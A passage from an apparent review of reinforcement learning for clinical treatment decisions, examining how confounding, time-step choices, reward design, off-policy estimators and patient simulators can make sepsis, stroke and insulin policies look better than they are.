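A policy can have a favourable value estimate even when the policy or the data behind it contains a serious mistake. Some mistakes arise when analysts turn hospital records into states, treatments and rewards, and better processing can remove them. Others arise because the records lack something that mattered, such as a doctor's reason for stopping a drug, and reprocessing the same records cannot rule those out.

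### Little treatment for the sickest patients

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a standard algorithm on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, published the AI Clinician later that year. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. Most such patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many died anyway. The records had no comparable untreated patients, so no bad outcomes lowered the algorithm's estimate for withholding treatment. The researchers found the error by looking at what the policies recommended, and a value estimate alone would not have revealed it. Cautious methods such as batch-constrained Q-learning should prevent it.

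Giving the algorithm too few treatments to choose from caused a different problem. When it could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluid and vasopressors as options.

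Gottesman and colleagues also showed how much a policy's advice can depend on chance. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state and learned a policy. The sorting method starts from random points, so they repeated the process four times with different starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26 percent of the time, and only 14 percent with 200 clusters. Either the treatments are almost equally good in most of these states or most of the advice is noise, and in both cases a doctor has little reason to follow one run's policy rather than another's.

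The value estimates were unreliable too. Rewards ran from −100 for death to 100 for survival, with a discount factor of 0.95, and stays averaged 13 steps. A policy that saved everyone would therefore score about 51. A model learned from the records estimated the new policy's score at about 70, which would require saving everyone and cutting stays to about half their length. A doubly robust estimate, which builds on such a model, appeared to favour the policy over the clinicians. This apparent advantage disappeared with a method that did not use the model.

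Gottesman and several of the same researchers turned these warnings into *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* in January 2019. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) credits Gottesman's 2019 work with identifying seven evaluation pitfalls, including unsuitable off-policy methods and too little analysis of confounding.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues posted a critique of the AI Clinician in February 2019. Its developers replied the following month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), rejecting most of the criticisms but conceding some.

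In the most important reanalysis, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors usually scored higher than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling. The learned policy's developers reply that this method discards every patient who received either treatment, which leaves only the healthiest. For example, if 95 percent of untreated patients survive and 80 percent of all patients do, a policy of treating nobody will score 95 percent and the clinicians 80 percent.

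Jeter and colleagues suspected that the AI Clinician's own score had the same flaw. The developers reply that a bias towards healthy patients would have made their policy recommend no drugs most of the time, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. But this reply is about how the policy learned, while the criticism is about importance sampling, which the developers used only afterwards to estimate the policy's value. A policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still score well because of a few patients whose treatment matched its recommendations and who were likely to survive anyway.

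The developers have a stronger case against Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the results. That attempt used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, so it left out patients who never needed one of the treatments. Deciding whether to start a drug is among the hardest choices in sepsis care. Jeter and colleagues also showed one patient's blood pressure alongside their own model's recommendations. The patient's mean pressure stayed near 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours while the doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues suspect the doctors had a reason that was not recorded, and point out that a single case from another model is not evidence about theirs.

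To show that their policy was cautious, the developers report that in 513 of its 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 percent of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5 percent of the time or less. The developers also used their model of how patients move between states to simulate 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47 percent, compared with 22.5 percent in the data. The model therefore reproduces the average mortality under the care it learned from, but the test gives no evidence about treatments that doctors rarely chose.

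The two sides also disagreed about the system's goal. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to respond quickly to falling blood pressure. The developers chose survival at 90 days, because trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and because treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival. The developers agreed that four-hour steps are "quite coarse" and said that the system was far from ready for use as a medical device.

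### Treatments paired with their own effects

*Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines a timing error that can reverse a policy's advice even when doctors assign treatments at random. The error arises when analysts divide a hospital stay into four-hour steps and take both the patient's state and the treatment from the same step, so the state includes measurements taken after the treatment began.

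| Time | Event | Role in misaligned data | Role in correctly aligned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:45 | Blood pressure is 54 | State for the previous step | State for the 08:00 decision |
| 08:30 | Norepinephrine starts | Treatment for 08:00 to 12:00 | Treatment for 08:00 to 12:00 |
| 11:00 | Blood pressure is 72 | State for the 08:00 decision | State for the 12:00 decision |

In the misaligned data, the doctor appears to have given norepinephrine to a patient whose blood pressure was already 72. The drug had raised the pressure to that level, but the reading appears in the data as if it came before the decision to treat.

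Suppose 1,000 patients have low blood pressure at eight in the morning, and doctors toss a coin to decide who gets a vasopressor.

| Blood pressure by noon | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | 360 of 400 (90%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
| Still low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 210 of 350 (60%) |
| All | 400 of 500 (80%) | 345 of 500 (69%) |

The vasopressor raises survival by 11 percentage points. An algorithm finds this benefit when the data are correctly aligned, because all 1,000 patients are then in the same state, low blood pressure. Misaligned data group the patients by their blood pressure at noon. The drug then seems to make no difference among patients whose pressure has been restored, and seems to increase deaths among those whose pressure is still low, because the treated patients left in that group are the ones so ill that the drug failed. As a result,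 the algorithm learns to withhold vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, who need them.

Off-policy evaluation will not reveal the error if the test data have the same misalignment. The policy learned partly from measurements taken after each decision, but at the bedside it would receive only those taken before. The fix is simple and needs no new data: Sun and Tang build the state from all data up to the end of one window and pair it with the treatment in the next. Researchers who find the error in an existing policy still have to retrain and re-evaluate it.

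### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Even with correct alignment, averaging can obscure changes that begin and end within a single time step. If a patient's blood pressure collapses at nine and recovers by eleven, the four-hour average may look normal. Sun and Tang cite a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues in which shortening the step from four hours to one significantly changed the learned policy.

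Shorter steps can leave fewer stays that match a policy throughout, because each stay contains more decisions. An 80-hour stay has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. If doctors agree with a policy 90 percent of the time at each step, about 12 percent of 80-hour stays match it throughout with four-hour steps, but only 0.02 percent do with one-hour steps. Agreement is likely to be higher over shorter steps, since a drip running at nine o'clock is usually still running at ten, but it would have to reach 97.4 percent per hour to keep the share of matching stays at 12 percent.

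Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients, using batch-constrained Q-learning for each. They scaled the fluid levels to the step length, so that 500 millilitres in four hours counted the same as 125 in one. They also tested each policy on data divided into steps of other lengths, because testing each only on its own step length would in effect have meant using different tests.

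The four-hour test data contained no patient states for the second, third and fourth hours, so Sun and Tang tested one-hour policies by repeating the policy's first choice for all four hours and adding up the fluid. A one-hour policy can normally respond to a sudden change after an hour, but this test prevents it from doing so. Repeating a four-hour policy's choice over four one-hour steps does not put that policy at a disadvantage.

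Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps had the best and most stable results overall when the estimate of clinicians' behaviour stayed fixed during training. The pattern across step sizes was different when a neural network learned this behaviour alongside the policy, so step size cannot be chosen independently of the rest of the method. Because all the scores come from weighted importance sampling, they are evidence that the usual four-hour step is a poor default, but they do not show that a one-hour policy would save more patients.

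Fixed time steps of any length also hide the irregular timing of doctors' decisions. Frost and colleagues warn that standard evaluation on past records cannot detect the resulting weakness if researchers divided the test records the same way.

### A gain that depended on the reward

The choice of reward can also make a policy look like an improvement. Rhee studied a learned policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after ischaemic stroke, in which a clot or narrowing blocks blood flow to the brain. The policy chose among six drug strategies, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The data came from a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals, and the main analysis used 44,894 patients from the period after a 2018 guideline update.

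The standard reward was based mainly on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. One point on that scale changed the reward by 0.167. Rhee trained a policy by conservative Q-learning and used fitted Q-evaluation to compare it with the doctors.

The standard reward mixes the effect of treatment with how ill patients were on arrival. To separate them, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts recorded before treatment. It explained 70 percent of the variation. The adjusted reward was

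−(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

so a patient scored well by doing better than expected. Rhee also tried adding a penalty for patients whose condition worsened markedly within 72 hours, with and without the same kind of adjustment.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard plus penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
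| Adjusted disability | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Adjusted disability and adjusted penalty | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Adjusted disability after one year | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

With the adjusted disability score and the unadjusted penalty, the gain became a loss of 0.0065. An analyst could therefore report a highly significant improvement, no improvement or a loss by changing only the reward. The p-values also overstate the certainty of the results, because their calculation assumes that 15 training runs on overlapping sets of the same patients are independent.

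Rhee attributes the apparent gain to "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that the reward measures severity as well as the effect of treatment, but this explanation is incomplete. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so adjusting for it raises the average value of every policy by the same amount. If the evaluation were accurate, the difference between two given policies would not change. A change suggests that fitted Q-evaluation did not separate the effect of severity from that of treatment, even though severity was recorded.

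Other differences may also have contributed. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the adjusted reward dropped the standard version's extra penalty for death and bonus for very good recovery. The one-year comparison has fewer of these differences because the final reward in both versions depends on disability alone, and the gain disappeared completely in that comparison.

The original gain was only 0.0069, or about 0.04 points on the disability scale. Rhee estimated a gain of only 0.0045 even after allowing for the possibility that the adjustment had removed 27 percent of a real benefit. A separate analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant difference between treatments in the rate of further strokes. There may have been little left to improve, since over 80 percent of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, already received the recommended blood thinners.

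A common check for hidden confounding gave false reassurance. The *E-value* measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which seems high enough to rule out any plausible factor. But the calculation used an unusual method that divides the gain by its standard error, so even a negligible gain can get a large E-value if the estimate is precise enough. The E-value also covers only unrecorded factors, so it did not address the problem here, which was a recorded factor.

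Rhee found that estimating a policy's gain directly from its own Q-values produced much larger errors. Over about 450 training runs, these estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee therefore recommends a six-step checklist that begins with fitted Q-evaluation and includes adjusting the reward for prognosis. None of three widely cited studies, including the AI Clinician, reported the first step. The checklist is based on data from one registry, and nobody has yet tested it on others.

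### Checking whether patients are comparable

Better analysis can deal with severity if it is on record. *Covariate balance* is a check on whether the analyst has done so. Once each patient has the right weight, groups that received different treatments should look alike in every recorded characteristic. For a single choice between treatment and no treatment, the condition is

average of [ S / e(S) if treated, otherwise 0 ] = average of [ S / (1 − e(S)) if untreated, otherwise 0 ]

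where S is a characteristic such as severity and e(S) is the probability of treatment for patients with that value.

In the earlier example of confounding by indication, doctors gave a drug to 50 of 500 mildly ill patients and 400 of 500 severely ill ones. Each treated mild patient counts 1/0.1 = 10 times and each treated severe patient 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighted treated group therefore contains 500 mild and 500 severe patients, as does the weighted untreated group. If the analyst wrongly assumed that everyone had the same 45 percent chance of treatment, 89 percent of the treated group would be severely ill, compared with 18 percent of the untreated group, and the check would fail.

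Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the usual MIMIC-III sepsis problem, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps. They compared groups of patients who had received different sequences of treatments up to each step. Among patients held back for testing, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps and less alike after that.

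The number of possible sequences helps explain this. There are 25² = 625 after two steps, or about 30 patients per sequence in a cohort of 20,000. After three steps there are 15,625, or about one patient per sequence, and comparing groups becomes almost meaningless. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five fluid levels, the number of sequences grew more slowly, and weighting helped for four steps. Sample size also mattered. In the full problem, weighting helped for three steps among the training patients, but only two when the researchers cut that group to the size of the test group.

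Analysts often cap large weights or rescale them to reduce noise. With either technique, balance appeared to improve throughout the stay, but Spear and colleagues show that the later improvement is an artifact of the technique. After enough steps, every patient's weight reaches the cap, so the weighted comparison becomes the same as the unweighted one. Rescaling has much the same effect when only one patient remains in each group. Analysts who relied on either technique would therefore get the most reassuring results where they had the least data.

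Spear and colleagues conclude that either the published sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for long series of decisions, but their results cannot show which. They had to build their own model of how clinicians choose treatments because the studies had not published one, and a better model might have maintained balance for longer. Fitted Q-evaluation does not use these weights, so the imbalance does not directly show that its estimates are wrong. But nobody has shown that the patients are comparable after about the first eight hours.

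Spear and colleagues describe the check as a test for hidden confounding, but even a perfect result would not rule it out, because an analyst cannot compare groups on a characteristic that nobody recorded. If doctors give a treatment only to patients who look well, and nobody records how patients look, the groups can match on all 38 recorded features and still differ in their chances of survival. More analysis of the same records cannot solve this problem, so researchers need new measurements or a trial that assigns treatments at random.

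### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

Missing labels for comfort care distort concordance analysis and can also cause errors in a learned policy. Doctors may stop vasopressors for a worsening patient who is receiving comfort care, but guidelines recommend the opposite for a patient doctors are trying to save. A model that cannot distinguish these two groups may reduce treatment for patients who could survive.

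Hangqi Ren presented *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* at an American medical informatics symposium in November 2026. The paper tests two models for this fault. The imitation model learns to predict doctors' doses from the patient's measurements, earlier doses and the reward still to come. The alternative model combines imitation with conservative Q-learning and does not use earlier doses as an input.

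The imitation model scored better on standard measures. Its average squared error in predicting doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the alternative, and its value under fitted Q-evaluation was 65.3, compared with 63.4. The researchers then tested how each model responded to lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Guidelines use a high level as a sign that a patient needs more resuscitation. For each of 15 lactate levels, they set lactate to that level throughout each patient's 24-hour window, left all other measurements unchanged and recorded the recommended doses.

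As lactate rose, the alternative model steadily increased treatment, by about 10 percent in total. The imitation model reduced treatment by about 15 percent at moderate to high lactate levels, then partly reversed that reduction at extreme levels. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in vasopressors, but the measurement combines vasopressors with fluid, so it does not show which of them fell.

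In a separate test of vasopressor dosing, the researchers lowered only the blood pressure in the models' inputs, then lowered it while also raising heart rate and lactate, as happens when shock gets worse. The alternative model increased the dose more steeply in the second, more dangerous situation, while the imitation model increased it at almost the same rate in both.

The researchers attribute the imitation model's behaviour to comfort care. This is plausible, but they had no labels to confirm which patients had moved to comfort care. The test may also have contributed, because few real patients have extremely high lactate while everything else stays the same, so the model may have been extrapolating. The two models also differ in their inputs, training and use of Q-values, and it is not possible to tell from the comparison which difference mattered. The lactate and blood pressure results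 each come from a single training run per model.

Even so, the audit detects an error that the standard scores missed: a model can predict doctors' doses very accurately and still move the dose in the wrong direction in response to a warning sign. The audit needs only the model, past records and a guideline that specifies which way the dose should move. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* presents it as a way to reject unsafe policies, and says that policies that pass still need testing in live care.

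Searching the clinical notes for comfort-care decisions would remove some of these patients from the training data, but it would miss those whose doctors began to withhold treatment before anyone recorded the decision. The researchers add that end-of-life decisions vary with race, ethnicity and income, so a model that copies them could undertreat some groups more than others.

### Moving a policy to another setting

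A policy that is right for the patients whose records produced it can be wrong for others. Suppose that more fluid lowers survival from 75 to 70 percent in patients who have already had two litres, but raises it from 60 to 75 percent in patients who have had none, and that the records do not show whether a patient has already had fluid. In intensive care, 90 percent of patients have already had two litres, compared with 10 percent in the emergency department.

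| Setting | Survival without more fluid | Survival with more fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 73.5% | 70.5% |
| Emergency department | 61.5% | 74.5% |

An algorithm that learns from intensive care data correctly advises against giving more fluid in intensive care. If a hospital used the same policy in its emergency department, survival would be 13 percentage points lower than if the policy advised giving more fluid. Including the fluid each patient had already received in the algorithm's state would solve this problem, but analysts would first have to know that earlier fluid was the relevant difference between the two settings.

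Nauka and colleagues examined the transfer of sepsis treatment policies from intensive care to emergency care in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025). The comfort-care audit cites their work as independent evidence that policies trained in intensive care have problems in new settings.

The audit's own test of transfer was much milder. The researchers ran both models, without retraining, on MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. The imitation model still got worse. It had already failed to account for the added danger when heart rate and lactate rose as blood pressure fell, and on MIMIC-IV it responded in the wrong direction, recommending less vasopressor than when blood pressure fell alone. The alternative model continued to recommend more.

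Differences between hospitals can also be artefacts of the analysis. In the stroke registry, Rhee found that the policy's apparent advantage was larger at hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it more often, with a correlation of −0.495 between advantage and agreement. Adjusting the reward for prognosis shrank the correlation to −0.026. Without that adjustment, the pattern could have suggested which hospitals most needed the policy.

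Some hospitals cannot take part in such comparisons because their records are not detailed enough. When Komorowski and colleagues prepared to test the AI Clinician on data from other American hospitals, they found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. Many hospitals did not record the changing rates of infusion pumps, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drug patients were receiving at each step. They excluded every hospital whose data they doubted. This was reasonable, but the favourable result therefore applies only to hospitals with good records.

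## Experiments on simulated patients

Researchers can let a learned policy treat simulated patients until they recover or die. They can also first estimate the policy's value from simulated records, as they would from hospital records, and then compare the estimate with the policy's actual results. Making that comparison with real patients would require a clinical trial.

### Simulators built from physiology and from records

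The UVA/Padova simulator models type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. Its 300 virtual patients differ in their sensitivity to insulin, their sugar stores and how fast their stomachs empty. Equations for these processes predict how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, even at insulin doses that no doctor would try.

According to Frost and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the simulator, which can replace animal studies, including those of "artificial pancreas" algorithms that adjust insulin automatically. Developers who skip animal testing still need a human trial. The approval covers only one disease and one stage of testing, so it does not extend to simulators of sepsis.

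According to Alif and colleagues, ICU-Sepsis adapts the AI Clinician's method of sorting patients' conditions into states, in this case 713, and counting the transitions between them. To simulate a patient, a computer uses these counts rather than equations for the body, drawing each next state at random in the recorded proportions until the patient survives or dies.

### A simulated trial of fixed time steps

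Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 forced irregular records into equal time steps. Careful analysts avoid the indexing error in sepsis data by pairing each treatment with measurements from the window before it, but this can create a different error. For example, a nurse might find high blood sugar at 8:30 and raise the insulin dose at 8:44. With four-hour windows, the state for the 8:00 decision comes from measurements taken between 4:00 and 8:00, when blood sugar may have been normal. The nurse then appears to have raised insulin for no reason, and the high reading looks like the result of the higher dose.

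Frost and colleagues looked for such cases among 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 high readings followed by a dose increase, after a median of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a decrease or a stop, after a median of 8 minutes. Fixed time windows reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70 percent of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. This happens because the delays are short. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window about 77 percent of the time and the same four-hour window 94 percent of the time. Averaging also hid many readings outside the normal range.

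To test how this affects a policy, the researchers ran a trial on 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. They modified a published reimplementation of the UVA/Padova simulator so that each insulin dose stayed in place for a random time between ten minutes and two hours. To simulate a competent but imperfect clinician, they used a policy that had learned by trial and error in the simulator, and generated 10 million steps of records with it. They then trained three kinds of policy on these records: one that imitates the clinician, one that uses implicit Q-learning and one that uses conservative Q-learning. They trained each kind 50 times on every version of the data and tested it on six patients left out of training.

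Each test lasted 48 simulated hours, or less if blood sugar reached an extreme that would probably kill a real patient. The reward was highest when blood sugar stayed between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre. The table gives the results for the two Q-learning methods.

| Timing in the training records | True result compared with the simulated clinician | Estimate from fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
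| Original, irregular | clearly better | fairly accurate |
| A separate decision every ten minutes | slightly better with implicit Q-learning only | fairly accurate |
| Two-hour averages | no better | far too high |
| Four-hour averages | worse | far too high |

With four-hour averages, results were up to 60 percent worse than with the original timing. The imitating policy did especially badly on averaged data, and nearly all of its tests ended early because of extreme blood sugar. The pattern was similar in a preliminary test without patients. A program that could see only part of a grid had to reach a goal square without stepping into lava, and each move lasted either one step or three.

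For policies trained on averaged records, fitted Q-evaluation predicted 1.5 to 3 times the reward the policies achieved, because it used the same averaged records and repeated their errors. A research team with only those records would have seen a large predicted improvement and might have begun a human trial of a policy that was worse than existing care.

Frost and colleagues propose three mechanisms:

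- Averaged records contain sequences that never happened, such as a dose increase at normal blood sugar, and the policy learns from them.
- Records with a decision every ten minutes keep events in order but make the dose look easier to correct than it is. A policy may choose a large dose and then have to leave it running for two hours.
- Splitting one two-hour decision into twelve gives the policy more chances to stray into unfamiliar states.

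The last mechanism could explain why policies trained on ten-minute steps performed worse than expected even when they could change the dose every ten minutes, but the experiment did not test the mechanisms separately.

The researchers' remedy is to keep the real times and change the learning target to

r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in between. With ten-minute steps and γ at 0.99, the value of a state two hours away counts for 0.99¹², or 89 percent. Only one study in the review had modelled irregular decision times in this way.

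The size of the loss may not carry over to intensive care. The virtual patients had only a few measurements, which may have made the policies more sensitive to averaging. The simulated clinician also acted at random times, while real doctors act sooner when a patient is getting worse. Doses changed every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged about four decisions. But the trial compared the usual evaluation directly with the true result, which is impossible with hospital records alone, and showed that the evaluation can miss a serious fault completely.

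### Invented diseases

EpiCare, a 2024 benchmark by Hargrave and colleagues, generates fictional diseases, each with 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms. The learner sees the symptoms but not the state, and can give a patient up to eight treatments in a row. It earns up to 100 points if the patient recovers, minus deductions for symptoms and treatment, and loses points if the symptoms become extreme and the patient suffers an adverse event.

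The training data came from a simulated trial that re-randomised patients at every decision, giving higher probability to treatments that work well on average. For comparison, the researchers built a standard-care policy. It has access to each treatment's average effectiveness but not to the patient's state, and it avoids treatments that would worsen an already severe symptom.

With 131,072 patients for each of eight diseases, conservative Q-learning averaged 78.0 points and 20 adverse events per 10,000 patients. A standard Q-learning network averaged 75.2 points and 25 events, implicit Q-learning 72.5 points and 22 events, and standard care 39.3 points and 31 events. Three of the seven learners scored below standard care.

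No real trial of this kind is nearly that large. The largest one Hargrave and colleagues cite had 2,876 patients. The standard network needed about 2,048 patients to beat standard care, and with fewer than 256 it did worse than choosing treatments at random. The source of the data also matters, as the results for one of the diseases show. Standard care scored 47.8 on that disease.

| Learner | Trial data, 131,072 patients | Trial data, 2,048 patients | Records of standard care |
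|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 79.4 | 38.1 | 54.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.5 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Standard Q-learning network | 77.0 | 52.9 | −59.6 |

The standard network has no protection against overrated treatments. It does well on trial data, where randomisation produces many different choices, but fails on records of standard care, where choices vary much less. Hospital records are more like the last column, in which only conservative Q-learning and one other learner beat standard care. In a harder version of EpiCare, where patients with the same disease also respond differently, conservative Q-learning's score fell by about 17 points.

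However, EpiCare hardly tests planning. Hargrave and colleagues tried several discount factors for conservative Q-learning, and zero worked best, so the policy considered only the immediate result. This works in EpiCare because every disease state has at least one treatment that usually cures it. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about delayed harm, such as lung injury a day after a patient receives fluid.

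The researchers also compared off-policy estimates with true scores, using another 131,072 patients per disease. For conservative Q-learning, weighted importance sampling was typically wrong by 11 points. A method that predicts outcomes with a regression model was typically wrong by 106, and it scored all of these policies above 100, the highest possible result. Estimates were accurate to within about two points for the policy that least needs evaluating, which imitated the trial's treatment choices.

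Hargrave and colleagues did not report whether the estimates would have ranked the seven learners correctly, but they did compare estimated and true scores among 32 policies from the same learner. The correlation was about 0.9 for imitation with importance sampling, but between −0.33 and 0.19 for conservative Q-learning, depending on the estimator. It was low for conservative Q-learning partly because the policies were nearly equal, with average scores between 75.6 and 80.0 on all eight diseases. An estimator with a typical error of 11 points could not be expected to separate them.

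### One simulator for each patient

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate simulator for each of 770 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Simplified physiological equations describe how oxygen, lactate, urine output and other measurements respond to oxygen support, vasopressors and fluid, and a neural network corrects the equations to fit that patient's record. A policy makes up to 20 decisions over 96 hours, either every 4.8 hours or at intervals it chooses, from half an hour to 36 hours.

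The main score is a version of the SOFA organ-failure score, and lower is better. Safety depends on lactate, with 4 millimoles per litre as the danger line. Wang and colleagues report the share of time below the line, the hours above it, the highest value and the total excess:

excess = ∫ max(0, lactate(t) − 4) dt

By this measure, four hours at a lactate of 5 are as bad as two hours at 6. The average excess can be misleading, because most patients never exceed the threshold and a few who start with high lactate account for most of the total.

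These measures cover the whole 96 hours, but the safety penalty used to train some policies applied only at the moments of decision, so it could miss danger in between. The penalty made policies safer when they trained on the simulator of the patient they would treat, but it gave no consistent benefit when they trained on a model of similar patients or of all patients.

Better organ function did not always mean greater safety. With one algorithm that chose its own decision times, the average SOFA score (lower is better) was 5.39 when the algorithm trained on the patient's own simulator and 7.20 when it trained on the general model. Lactate was below the danger threshold about 90 percent of the time in both cases.

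The results of offline learning were less orderly. Conservative Q-learning scored 6.83 with data from the patient's own simulator, 7.05 with data from all training patients and 7.59 with data from similar patients. The policy based on similar patients did better than the one based on all training patients for only three of the ten test patients, although data from similar patients might be expected to be more useful. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithm handles treatments outside its data. Chance could also explain it, since scores varied widely between patients. When the researchers grouped patients differently and tested on 15, data from similar patients gave a better average score than data from all training patients (8.84 compared with 9.18).

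Even with the patient's own data, the offline methods did worse than the policy that generated it. That policy had learned by trial and error on the same patient's simulator, which no doctor can do. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the individual results as an upper limit on the benefit of personalised treatment, not as a method for new patients.

### Intervals for treatments missing from the records

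The earlier ICU-Sepsis figures show that a simulator's assumption about rare treatments can determine which policy looks best. In November 2026, Alif and colleagues proposed that researchers report a range for each policy instead of a single score.

The bottom of the range comes from assuming that every rare treatment is fatal, since no assumption could give a lower survival rate. The top comes from the simulator's usual averaging rule. This is a valid upper limit only if rare treatments have "no hidden benefit", meaning that they are no better than the average of the common ones in the same state. Without this condition, the top has to assume that rare treatments always save the patient:

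highest possible survival = lowest possible survival + p

where p is the probability that a patient ever receives a rare treatment. Until the first rare treatment, everything that happens to a patient comes from well-recorded transitions, so p is the same whatever anyone assumes.

| Policy | Patients who receive a rare treatment | Survival if rare treatments are fatal | If they are average | If they always save |
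|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that uses only common treatments | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.6% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random choice | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

One policy certainly beats another if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. The bottom of the best policy's range is 87.5. If rare treatments have no hidden benefit, the top of the clinicians' range is 78.2, so the best policy beats them. Without that condition, the clinicians' range reaches 89.2 and the best policy may not beat them. Alif and colleagues examined 19 policies in this way, and without the condition none could be shown to beat either the clinicians or random choice.

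In a larger set of comparisons where at least one policy used rare treatments, the data were enough to settle 6.6 percent of them without the condition and 46.3 percent with it. Half of the extra results failed if rare treatments had just 9 percent of their largest possible hidden benefit. For one of the policies, a tenth of that maximum would raise survival by only 0.4 percentage points.

Alif and colleagues checked the method in another sepsis simulator, whose true rules they knew. When they used the true probabilities for common treatments, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. The theorem guaranteed 110,330 of these, but the other 41,907 depended on the no-hidden-benefit condition. When they instead estimated the probabilities from simulated records, as any real benchmark must, 10.6 percent of the certified comparisons were wrong. Ranges that also rigorously accounted for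 this sampling error covered 94 percent of the scale and were too wide to settle any comparison. The proposal therefore makes one hidden assumption explicit but does not solve the problem of small samples.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

Training a policy in a simulator favours whatever earns the most reward there, which can include actions that only work because the simulator is wrong. In MedGym's sepsis equations, fluid raises oxygen and urine output and lowers lactate. No term represents the harm of too much fluid, and the reward penalises heavy use of vasopressors but not of fluid. Unless the neural network's correction accounts for this harm, a policy could learn to give too much fluid and still score well.

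Testing the policy in the simulator it learned from would not reveal this. The same concern applies to patient *digital twins*, computer models that follow an individual patient's condition as new data arrive. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, trained a twin on the records of 10,000 artificial patients and then scored policies inside it. The program that generated the patients contained the true rules, so testing the policies there could have shown where the twin was wrong.

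Their twin also limits how fast a patient can change. Every measurement ranges from 0 to 1 and can move by at most 0.05 per step, which keeps long simulations stable. But this limit also rules out a sudden collapse in blood pressure under any treatment, so a policy that would cause one in a real patient could pass the test.

Simulators fitted to patient records also inherit the confounding in those records. In the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to severely ill patients, a simulator that left out severity would predict 17 percent mortality if nobody received the drug and 36 percent if everyone did. The true figures would be 30 and 24 percent.

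Alif and colleagues measured a similar effect in the simulator with known rules. When they built a benchmark from its records using the full patient state, 7.5 percent of certified comparisons were wrong. That share rose to 43.7 percent when they left out whether patients had diabetes, but was 9.8 percent when they left out blood sugar as well. The error rate therefore depends on which facts are missing, and nobody knows which facts are missing from real records.

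Wang and colleagues point out that checking a simulator against a second set of hospital records would not solve the problem, because those records also show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. They think showing that a simulator is right about other treatments would take experimental evidence from patients, records that cover more treatments together with suitable causal assumptions, or independent tests of the simulator's physiology.

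## Experiments on how clinicians use treatment recommendations

Developers often respond to doubts about a learned policy by letting it advise but not act. A clinician then accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation, an arrangement called a *clinician in the loop*. This protects patients from a bad recommendation only if the clinician notices the error, has the time and information to judge it, and is willing to overrule the system. If each condition were met nine times out of ten, independently of the others, 27 percent of bad recommendations would still reach patients (1 − 0.9³).

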